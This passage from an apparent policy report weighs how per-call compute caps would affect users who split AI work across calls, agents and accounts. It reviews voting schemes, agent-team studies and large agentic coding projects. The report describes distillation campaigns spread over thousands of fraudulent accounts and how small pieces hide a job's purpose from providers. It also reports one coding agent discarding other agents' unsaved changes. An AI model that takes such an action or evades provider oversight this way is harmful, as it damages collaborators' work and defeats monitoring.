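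*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys et al., 2026) compares making longer attempts with making more attempts at writing programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. In each turn, its basic agent writes a program and its proof, then receives Lean's error messages to use in the next turn. For a given total number of model calls, the best results came from attempts of about 6 to 16 turns, with any remaining calls used for fresh attempts. With GPT-5 on one of the two benchmarks, a second attempt helped more than extending the first after about 22 calls. At 32 turns and 16 attempts per problem, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74.1% of one benchmark and 62.1% of the other. A cap that allows 16 turns would hardly affect this agent, but a cap of one turn would prevent it from using the error messages.

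Gloeckle and colleagues also built a system that divides the proof among many agents and keeps whatever they prove. With this system, a second independent attempt was not worthwhile until about 1,200 calls. A cap that counted all those calls together could therefore interrupt an attempt while continuing it was still worthwhile.

In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) treat a proof as two stages, finding the key idea and carrying it out. They divide a budget of eight 200,000-token blocks among one, two, four or eight attempts. Suppose the model has the same chance q of finding the idea in every block, and can always complete the proof in the block where it finds the idea. Then every division of the budget succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^8, so capping each attempt at one block does not lower the chance of success.

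The result changes if the proof takes longer to carry out. Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of finding the idea in each block, and the proof always needs one more block after that. Eight one-block attempts then never succeed. Four two-block attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.98^4, or 8%, because each has to find the idea in its first block. One eight-block attempt can find the idea in any of its first seven blocks, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^7, or 13%. Hasan and colleagues prove that one long attempt is the best use of the budget when ideas are rare and carrying them out takes more than a block.

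One test gave models a short sketch of the key idea for each of 57 olympiad problems, with three runs per problem. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs in the first of eight blocks and only six more in the other seven, so splitting the work should hurt its results little. Claude Opus 4.8 benefited more from additional blocks, and predictions that treated each new block as an independent attempt fit its results poorly.

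A low cap on tokens per attempt can severely limit one small model and barely affect another. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) raised the budget for one attempt from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens on a set of mathematics problems. The share that Ministral-3 3B solved from scratch rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4 E4B's share stayed between 10% and 12%.

A cap on each attempt would least hinder tasks that fit comfortably within it and have a reliable automatic check, such as short formal proofs, programming problems with good tests, or searches for a number with an easily tested property. It would hinder long proofs, large programs and other work in which a good idea is useless until the model has spent a long time developing it, unless the user can continue the unfinished work in another call. However, a cap of a million tokens is large by the standard of these experiments. Yang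 and colleagues allowed about an eighth of that for a mathematics answer, and the only attempt planned by Hasan and colleagues that would have exceeded it was the undivided run of eight blocks, at up to 1.6 million tokens.

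## A million-step puzzle solved one step per call

Repeated sampling gives every call the whole problem, but an orchestrator can instead give each call a single small step. In November 2025, Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin used this method to solve a 1,048,575-move puzzle without a wrong move. Their system, MAKER, ran on a small, cheap model and used at least three calls for every move. Cognizant announced the result in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

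The puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Disks of different sizes start in a stack on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

### Why one long call fails

Apple researchers had already shown that reasoning models solve small versions of this puzzle perfectly but fail completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit rule in the prompt for finding every move, but their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

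*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) distinguishes planning, or deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, or carrying them out. In its test of execution alone, models received a list of words with a number for each, then one word per turn, and had to give the running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half its runs were still free of errors. This was partly because models were more likely to make mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. A fresh call that carries over only the current total would avoid this.

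Reasoning models did not have that weakness and completed many more steps. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 in one turn, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. But a model that gets each step right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, has only about a 10^−456 chance (0.999^1,048,575) of getting all 1,048,575 steps right.

### One move per call and a vote on every move

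Each MAKER call contains the rules, a short strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns its move and the new position, which the orchestrator puts into the next call. The state passed between calls therefore never grows beyond one move and the positions of 20 disks.

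Using separate calls doesn't by itself remove the problem of accumulating errors. If each call is right 99.9% of the time, the whole run still has a 10^−456 chance of success. What separate calls allow is a vote on every step. The orchestrator keeps asking for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose a call gives the right answer with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins with probability

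1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The formula comes from a classic gambling problem, in which two players bet until one is ahead by a fixed amount. To solve the puzzle, the right answer has to win all s votes, so the chance of a perfect run is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with one error per 1,000 answers. When k is 1, the first answer wins, so there is no real vote.

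| Lead required (k) | Chance of a perfect run | Expected calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^−456 | 1.05 million |
| 2 | 35% | 2.10 million |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.15 million |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 4.20 million |

Tripling the number of calls raises the chance of success from almost zero to almost 100%. A longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. At the same error rate, a lead of k = 4 gives a 99.9% chance of completing a billion steps. The required lead grows with the logarithm of s, and the orchestrator runs a vote for each of the s steps, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s.

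Recovery isn't a useful measure here because a single long call almost never succeeds. Splitting takes time because, although the votes on one move can run in parallel, the orchestrator can't start the next move until it has the result. At two seconds a move, the puzzle would take 24 days.

### Discarding confused answers

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If they were, and one answer in 1,000 was wrong, the first two votes would both be wrong on only about one of the million moves. The MAKER team found considerably more such cases when it accepted every answer it could make sense of. The error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten once a response passed about 700 tokens. In one of these long responses, the model made an early mistake and then repeatedly argued with itself until it ran out of tokens.

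The team therefore discarded any response longer than 750 tokens and asked again. It also discarded answers in the wrong format instead of repairing them, because bad formatting often came from confused reasoning. This removed many of the shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. Some responses to that move had read a list of disks backwards, treating the bottom disk as the top one.

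To choose a model, the team measured error rates on a random sample of moves and projected the cost of a full run with a 95% chance of success. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors per move, and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token. But gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost of that group, by thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20b was cheaper still, but the team chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting the open model.

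The 3.15 million accepted answers, at no more than 750 tokens each, total at most 2.4 billion output tokens. That total is far above the million-token cap in the earlier example, but each answer uses less than a thousandth of the cap. A cap on single calls would have to be around a thousand tokens to interfere with this method, and a cap that low would block much ordinary use.

The MAKER team presents small pieces as a safety advantage, because an agent that sees only one step has little room to cause harm and is easier to audit. For a provider trying to work out what a customer is doing, the narrow view is a disadvantage. A single call shows one move and not what the moves are for. (In this case the repeated instructions give the puzzle away, but not every job has to repeat its purpose in each call.)

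### Several moves in one call

MAKER's developers also calculated what would happen if each call made m moves instead of one. In their model, votes agree only if all m moves match. If each move is correct with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability p^m, which shrinks as m grows. Wrong answers rarely match each other, because the error can occur at any of the m moves. The orchestrator therefore has to request more answers as m grows to collect the same number of useful votes. Compared with one move per call, the cost is multiplied by about 1/p^(m−1), which grows exponentially with m.

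How quickly the cost grows with the number of moves per call depends on the error rate. With p = 0.999, putting 100 moves in a call raises the cost by only 10%, 1,000 moves raise it 2.7-fold, and 10,000 moves raise it 22,000-fold. With p = 0.9, 100 moves in a call raise it about 34,000-fold. Splitting therefore makes the million-move run affordable, but with an accurate model each call can cover more than one move.

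The calculation also leaves out two opposing effects. Every call must reread the instructions, which favours larger pieces, but models tend to become less accurate as a call gets longer, which favours smaller ones. An orchestrator could also vote on each of the m moves separately, so that one late mistake would not waste the whole answer.

Small steps can be wasteful when a model is already reliable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes an experiment in which agents used software tools to complete well-defined data tasks. Agents that planned the whole job at the start, and changed the plan only when necessary, were as accurate as agents that reasoned before every action, and used a third to a half as many tokens.

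### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

The voting formula works only if p is above one half. Suppose a model gets one step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. With k = 3, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time. With k = 10, it wins less than 2% of the time. Extra votes make the result worse in this case, as they do with votes on whole answers. One such step is enough to ruin a run, even if the model gets every other step right.

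*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of n coloured pieces each must swap places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt included the winning strategy. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle with each method, and the average number of tokens it used per attempt at the largest version.

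| Method | 11 pieces a side (143 moves) | 12 a side (168 moves) | 13 a side (195 moves) | Tokens at 13 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 million |
| One move per call, voting with k = 3 | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

The voting scheme that completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi could not complete 195 moves of the checkers puzzle. o4-mini rarely made mistakes on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves, it usually chose the right move but left a piece out of a long row of identical ones when writing down the new position. Tower of Hanoi positions are easier to write down correctly because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help too, but they did not test it.

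Their own method, LEAD, uses larger pieces for the difficult moves. The orchestrator asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model work out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and takes a vote among these longer answers on the disputed move. A model that gets a hard move wrong at the start of a sequence will often get it right in the middle of one. Each call is still small, so LEAD would work under a cap of a million tokens per call. The same cap on the whole job would stop it at about a seventh of the tokens it needs.

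The hard moves differed largely from model to model, unlike in the competition mathematics in the previous section, where two models mostly failed on the same problems. A user who spreads the votes over several companies' models could therefore do better than one who stays with a single model, at least on tasks like this. Pushkin and Abbé raised the possibility of combining models but did not try it.

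No one knows how common such steps are in practical work. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) notes that a majority vote removes errors exponentially fast when agents err independently and do better than chance. The paper's own theory covers agents that fail to answer, but not agents that are confidently wrong or that fail together, and the checkers puzzle has both of those problems.

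### Carrying out a plan and finding one

Every MAKER prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Cognizant describes the system as flawlessly carrying out a known plan and names idea generation and planning as the next things to try.

Finding a plan one step at a time is harder, because a step can look good on its own and still lead nowhere. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested this with questions that a model answers by following links through a database of facts. When the model chose the most promising link at each point, its accuracy dropped quickly as the required path got longer, mostly because of bad choices at the start. Keeping several candidate paths did not fix this, since those choices still looked attractive. Exploring what would follow from each link before choosing worked better. Voting on the next link might not help,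 because every vote would be based on the same misleading evidence.

The MAKER team made a preliminary attempt to have the model do the splitting. Some calls generate ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the parts are small enough to solve. As the number of votes increased, gpt-4.1-mini reached a perfect score on multiplying two five-digit numbers. It reached 95% on six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication has a single right answer and well-known methods for breaking it up, which makes it very different from deciding how to design an experiment or a large program.

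Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for disk moves, but two paragraphs of analysis or two versions of a computer program will almost never match word for word, even when both are good. The team suggests asking a model whether answers are equivalent, but that model would make its own errors, and AI judges in the repeated-sampling experiments were often poor.

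### Work that needs no model at all

A short program can print the full solution to the Tower of Hanoi. Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models that fail to write out the moves can write this program. A user who is allowed to run code therefore needs one call instead of three million. The million-step run is strong evidence that an orchestrator can keep a long chain of calls free of errors, but it does little to show that the task needed much inference compute.

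Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, measured what happens when ordinary software takes over the parts of a job that have an exact answer. The job was editing a three-dimensional scene from plain-English requests. Software identified the objects and the operation in each request, and the model filled in values such as distances and handled anything ambiguous. Gowda tested nine models, from one with 494 million parameters to Claude Fable 5.1, on 88 short cases.

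The smallest model's overall score rose from 27% to 85%, and its average answer shrank from 1,385 tokens to 26. Fable 5.1's overall score rose from 89% to 90%, but its score on choosing the operation fell from 100% to 86%. All nine models scored 86% on choosing the operation, and eight of the nine scored 91% on identifying the objects, as expected when the same software answers for all of them.

Labelling, in which the model has to name a part that has no name yet, was the task that was hard to decompose. No fixed rule gives the answer, so scores still depended on the model's capability, ranging from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. There were only nine labelling cases, so each is worth 11 points, and all the measurements come from a single editing program. Gowda also points out that the software relies on someone having already named the objects.

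Moving exact work into ordinary software reduces the inference compute that a cap would count, and it lets small models do jobs that otherwise need large ones. The remaining work may still need a strong model, but a task that can't be split isn't necessarily large. Naming a part of a scene, for example, takes very few tokens and would fit under almost any cap. A cap would really restrict only tasks that are both large and hard to divide, and neither the puzzles nor the scene editor includes one.

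### Separate questions in a single call

Users often put several unrelated questions into one call to save tokens. A low cap could force them to use separate calls, which should improve the answers to difficult questions. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in each of three separate calls, then combined them in one prompt without changing their wording. With ten GPQA-Diamond questions in the prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. The accuracy of several smaller open models fell much more.

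The models spent less reasoning on each question as the number of questions grew. They weren't running out of room, since most responses used less than a quarter of the available context. In the typical open model, reasoning per question fell in proportion to k^(−0.54), where k is here the number of questions in the prompt. Ten questions together therefore got about 29% as much reasoning each as each would have got alone. The model shortened its reasoning by about the same fraction on easy and hard questions, and it started getting the hard ones wrong because they had little reasoning to spare.

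Putting several questions in one call did not reduce accuracy when they needed little reasoning, such as ones with a one-word factual answer. Li and colleagues grouped the easy questions together and gave the hard ones smaller groups or calls of their own. This used 43% fewer tokens on average than one question per call, with the same accuracy. The best number of questions per call therefore depends on the questions, even when there is no cap.

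These questions were as easy to split as possible because they were independent, so nothing had to pass from one to the next. Ten hard questions in ten calls typically use about three and a half times as many reasoning tokens as the same ten in one call, and the user gets more right answers. If the cap applies to each call, the extra computation doesn't count against the user.

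## Teams of agents compared with a single agent

Most large jobs have different kinds of parts, and some parts need the results of others. Developers often give such jobs to a team of agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action such as a web search, reading the result and then choosing the next action. Each agent makes its own calls and usually handles only part of the job.

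*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested five arrangements, for 260 configurations in all, and kept the tools and prompts the same throughout.

The single agent did the whole task in one loop of up to ten rounds. In the independent arrangement, three agents worked without seeing each other's results, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator model divided the task among three agents and checked their work for up to five rounds. In the decentralised arrangement, three agents debated for three rounds and then settled on an answer. The hybrid arrangement had an orchestrator but also let the agents send some messages directly to each other.

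### Tasks that suit a team

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the teams' recovery on each benchmark, treating the single agent as the unsplit version.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 1.57 | 1.81 | 1.81 (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.09 (decentralised) |
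| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.06 (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 1.02 | 0.81 | 1.02 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft (sequential planning) | 56.8% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.61 (hybrid) |

Teams with a central orchestrator had an 80.8% higher success rate than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on sequential planning. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, which is of very little use for predicting how a team will do on a particular job.

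The agents' records show where the difference came from. In PlanCraft, which uses Minecraft's crafting rules, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, move six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third craft the wall. But looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful, and the rest of the team's effort went into messages.

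In the finance example, a single agent searched for news of a merger, skimmed company filings, and then followed one lead after another without searching broadly enough. The centralised team had one agent on regulation and news, one on the filings and one on the effects on the company's operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where teams did better on work that can proceed in parallel and worse where each step depends closely on the one before.

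Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This fits the small losses on software repair, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. The threshold comes from a regression term for how the benefit of extra agents changes with the single agent's success rate. That term is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for similarities between results on the same benchmark. A much less surprising finding does remain significant, that success rates are higher on tasks where single agents already do well. On Workbench, where single agents were well above the threshold, the decentralised team still gained 5.6%.

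### What coordination adds to the bill

Kim and colleagues measured overhead in turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. The last column below applies their figures to the running example of a 100-million-token job, assuming turns are equally long in every arrangement.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Error factor | Tokens for the example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
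| Single agent | 7.2 | none | 1.0 | 100 million |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 158 million |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 363 million |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 385 million |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 615 million |

With a cap of a million tokens per piece, the user would need at least 158 to 615 pieces, depending on the arrangement, instead of 100. But a user would have little reason to choose the hybrid, which uses the most tokens. It succeeded on 45.2% of tasks overall, compared with 46.6% for a single agent and 47.7% for the decentralised team.

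The error factor estimates, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work resulted from errors spreading through the team. It was highest for independent agents, whose work was not checked before it went into the final answer, and lowest where an orchestrator checked the work. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the error factor of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once the regression included the other measures of coordination, the error factor by itself had no significant effect on success.

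### Equal budgets and a user who can spend more

The study was designed to give teams and single agents equal budgets, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Equal budgets are the right way to test whether coordination uses compute efficiently, but a per-piece cap doesn't limit the total compute someone can use. With a budget of a million tokens, an equal-budget test compares one agent using a million with three agents using about 333,000 each. Under a per-piece cap of a million, all three agents can use the full million, and the user can add a fourth, so a team that loses slightly at equal budgets might catch up.

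Unequal budgets weaken that argument. The single agent could take ten rounds, while the decentralised team could take 27 (three agents, three debate rounds, three steps in each). Kim and colleagues' figures for successes per thousand tokens also imply that teams used more tokens than single agents, from about 1.3 times as many for the independent team to 4.8 times for the hybrid. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies of agent teams, classifies their budgets as only approximately matched. The results may therefore already include some of the benefit of extra compute.

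More compute is also unlikely to help the crafting team, because two of its three agents had nothing to do. But nobody would need to split a three-turn task like this one to get under a cap. The study has no example of the case that matters most for a cap, a job of many millions of tokens in which every step depends on the one before.

Its predictions are rough as well. The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in success on configurations it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A much simpler regression, using only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing. The full regression did pick the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but for each of three newer AI models it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would come first. The researchers used only 20 tasks each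 for software repair and the command line, so a single result there has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

The main models tested, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old and well behind the best. Kim and colleagues also checked newer models, which gives some idea of whether better models make teams unnecessary. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%. Teams still helped there, though these models have also been surpassed.

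### When agents have something to tell each other

A team can also beat a single agent just by making more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates this effect from that of communication. In one of the audited studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A vote among the five agents' first answers, taken before they had read each other's, scored 74.7%, so the debate made the answers worse. Across the audit, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used repeated samples or a comparable budget.

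Debate is expensive because every agent reads the others' answers. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round onwards each reads the other K − 1 answers from the round before. If r is the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary call, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers. With five agents, two rounds, and questions as long as answers (r = 0.5), that comes to 10 + 10 = 20. The user could have had a vote among 20 answers for the same number of tokens, with no messages passing between accounts.

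Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all the agents start with the same information, their messages cannot add any more. Talking may still help a model make better use of what it has, but so may more samples or longer reasoning. Messages can add information when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each know one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Any two who pool their bits still know nothing about the answer, but all three together can work it out. The finance agents were in a similar position, since each had read different material.

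A cap that counts tokens read can prevent any one agent from reading all the material, as when a job involves ten million tokens of documents and no call may exceed one million. If the answer depends on facts that different agents have seen, the agents have to communicate. That may not be enough, because they also have to recognise which facts are worth passing on and correctly interpret the ones they receive. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave debaters running on an open model different parts of the evidence for four-choice questions, they did worse than random guessing.

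### How large a team can usefully be

Reading and thinking also use the same token budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) models this trade-off for debates and derives a best group size that depends on the budget. The cap in the running example shows why there must be a best size. If each agent writes 10,000 tokens and reads everyone else's text, an agent in a group of 100 reads 990,000 tokens and has only 10,000 left for its own work. A per-call cap therefore limits how many agents can read everything the others write, but it doesn't limit the size of teams in which each agent reads only what it needs.

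Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web programming tasks. Total token use rose with every increase in team size. Token use per agent fell until teams reached around eight agents, then rose.

A cap on each agent or account would limit tokens per agent. If splitting only divided a fixed amount of work, doubling the number of agents would halve each one's share. In this workflow, however, going beyond about eight agents brought each of them closer to such a cap. Tokens per agent is a poor measure of a team's efficiency, because it can fall while the team's total token use rises. Wu and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the software at each team size.

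Extra agents also contribute less if they repeat one another. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a method for estimating, from a small trial, how many members of a team supply independent evidence. In some teams that number has a fixed limit, however many agents the user adds. Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents on web research and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. They also fitted a formula in which turns grow faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 for a team of ten. Extended to 100 agents, the formula gives about 7,700 turns, more than 1,000 times the single agent's number. That estimate is far outside the range they tested and assumes that the team keeps communicating in the same way.

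Better delegation could reduce the computation that teams of agents use. In *General learned delegation by clones*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to hand parts of a problem to copies of itself, each working in a separate short context. The training rewarded correct final answers and penalised long responses. On arithmetic with up to ten operations on large numbers, the trained model generated an average of 930 tokens per problem, compared with 1,924 for the original model and 1,455 for a version trained to be brief without delegation. The delegating model also solved more of these problems. With the same total computation, it improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents.

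Splitting therefore saved compute here, as it did for very long reasoning in fixed chunks. The saving may not carry over to other work, because arithmetic expressions are unusually easy to divide and the model was small. But the result suggests that the overheads Kim and colleagues reported arose partly because the models had never learned when to delegate.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that run long series of scientific experiments. The teams used more tokens than a single-agent system, but the total stayed within the same order of magnitude.

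### A compiler written in 2,000 sessions

The large software projects of 2026 are better evidence than benchmark studies about jobs of the size a cap would target, although they lack the controls of those studies. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

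That is an average of about 1.1 million tokens per session, which is close to the example cap even though the project had no cap to avoid. Each session consisted of many smaller calls. A cap of a million tokens per session would have required slightly shorter sessions, while the same cap on the whole job would have stopped the project after less than a thousandth of the work.

Each session began in a fresh working environment with no memory of earlier ones. The information the agents needed was in a shared repository, which stored files and a record of every change. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same task, the repository software made the second choose another. Carlini told the agents to keep instructions and progress notes up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug would often list the approaches that had failed. No agent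 coordinated the others. In each session, the agent read the notes and usually took the most obvious next problem.

Shared files solve much of the problem of carried state. The state can be much larger than any single call could hold, because an agent opens only the files it needs. The files contain ordinary text and code, so agents from any company can read them, unlike the encrypted reasoning that some providers tie to an account. But agents have to read a lot. Carlini's agents read 14 tokens for every one they wrote, and in a large project a new session spends considerable time learning the project's current state.

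The 16 agents made good progress while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to work on, but they stalled when the next goal was a single task, compiling the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini worked around this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault was in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. Splitting the task this way required a trustworthy compiler to compare against and a person to work out how to use it.

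The resulting compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on x86 machines, and the code it produced was less efficient than what GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The compiler expert Chris Lattner, in a review that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, compared it to a competent textbook implementation. Nobody gave a single uninterrupted agent the same job and budget, so it is unknown how much of that agent's performance the team recovered.

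### Planners, workers and the cost of bad coordination

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the coding company Cursor compared two versions of its software for coordinating agents, using the same models. Teams of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Planner agents divided the work and made the design decisions, and worker agents wrote the code. With the older version, agents running Grok 4.5 made more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, and Cursor paused the run. With the newer version, agents running the same model had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. The newer version had shared design documents, a neutral agent to settle conflicts, and a short guide that the agents maintained and every new agent received. All four combinations of models that Cursor tried with the newer version eventually passed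 the full test suite.

Coordination overhead therefore depends partly on engineering, and Kim and colleagues' percentages shouldn't be treated as constants. Lin suspects that these teams help mainly because each agent can devote its context to one narrow piece of work, and less because the agents work in parallel. If so, a cap that forces work into small pieces pushes users towards a method that some developers already prefer.

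The price depended heavily on the choice of models. The cheapest run used Claude Opus 4.8 to plan and Cursor's Composer 2.5 to do the work, and cost $1,339. Using GPT-5.5 for both cost $10,565. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the runs used between 2.6 billion and 14.7 billion tokens. Workers accounted for at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most. A company that supplied only the planning model would therefore see a small part of the compute, although those calls would contain the plan for the whole job.

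### Translating Bun

Some jobs are easy to split among agents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to translate Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Anthropic, which owns Bun, says in a guide to such projects that they suit teams of agents because there are many separate files to translate, the old code specifies what the new code should do, and existing tests can check the result. A simple script tracked progress by checking which translated files already existed, so any agent could take the next file without knowing what the others had done, and the job could stop and restart at any point.

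Even so, the agents interfered with each other when they shared a single copy of the code. One ran a command that discards unsaved changes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's solution, which was to ban such commands and split the agents among four copies of the code, with 16 agents per copy. They wrote about a million lines in under two weeks. The new version passed all the existing tests before it replaced the old one, and 19 faults found afterwards have since been fixed.

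The project used 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 690 million of output, which would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Willison (2026) also reports 72 billion input tokens read from the cache. If a compute cap counted those, the job's total would be 78.6 billion tokens instead of 6.6 billion, or 12 times as large. Under the example cap, the job would then take roughly 78,600 pieces instead of 6,600.

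## Model copying through thousands of accounts

Some AI companies have spread a single project over thousands of accounts to copy a competitor's model. They use a technique called distillation, in which a developer sends a large set of questions to one model and trains another, usually weaker, model to give similar answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is more contentious, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build rivals.

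Collecting the answers is as easy to split as repeated sampling, because the questions don't depend on one another. Answers collected through a thousand accounts are as useful to the developer as the same answers collected through one.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In the statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic describes three campaigns to copy Claude and attributes them to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns made over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer, or roughly one call) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 667 per account.

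| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

The average number of exchanges per account differed greatly between the campaigns. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each averaged between 3,400 and 34,000 exchanges. That leaves roughly 23,000 accounts for the other two companies, with about 570 exchanges each. If an account was active for a month, that would be 19 a day, which is normal for someone who uses Claude at work. A per-account limit might have caught Moonshot, but it would have had to be very strict to catch the other two.

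Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens. An account with 667 exchanges would pass the example cap of a million tokens only if its exchanges averaged more than 1,500 tokens. MiniMax's exchanges were probably that long, because coding agents read a lot of text on every call. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the three campaigns would have used 160 billion tokens, or an average of 6.7 million per account.

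Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the chip export controls that hold them back, so it stands to gain from the accusation. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three had responded publicly by the time of publication. The figure of 24,000 accounts leaves out any that Anthropic missed and includes any that it linked by mistake.

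### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

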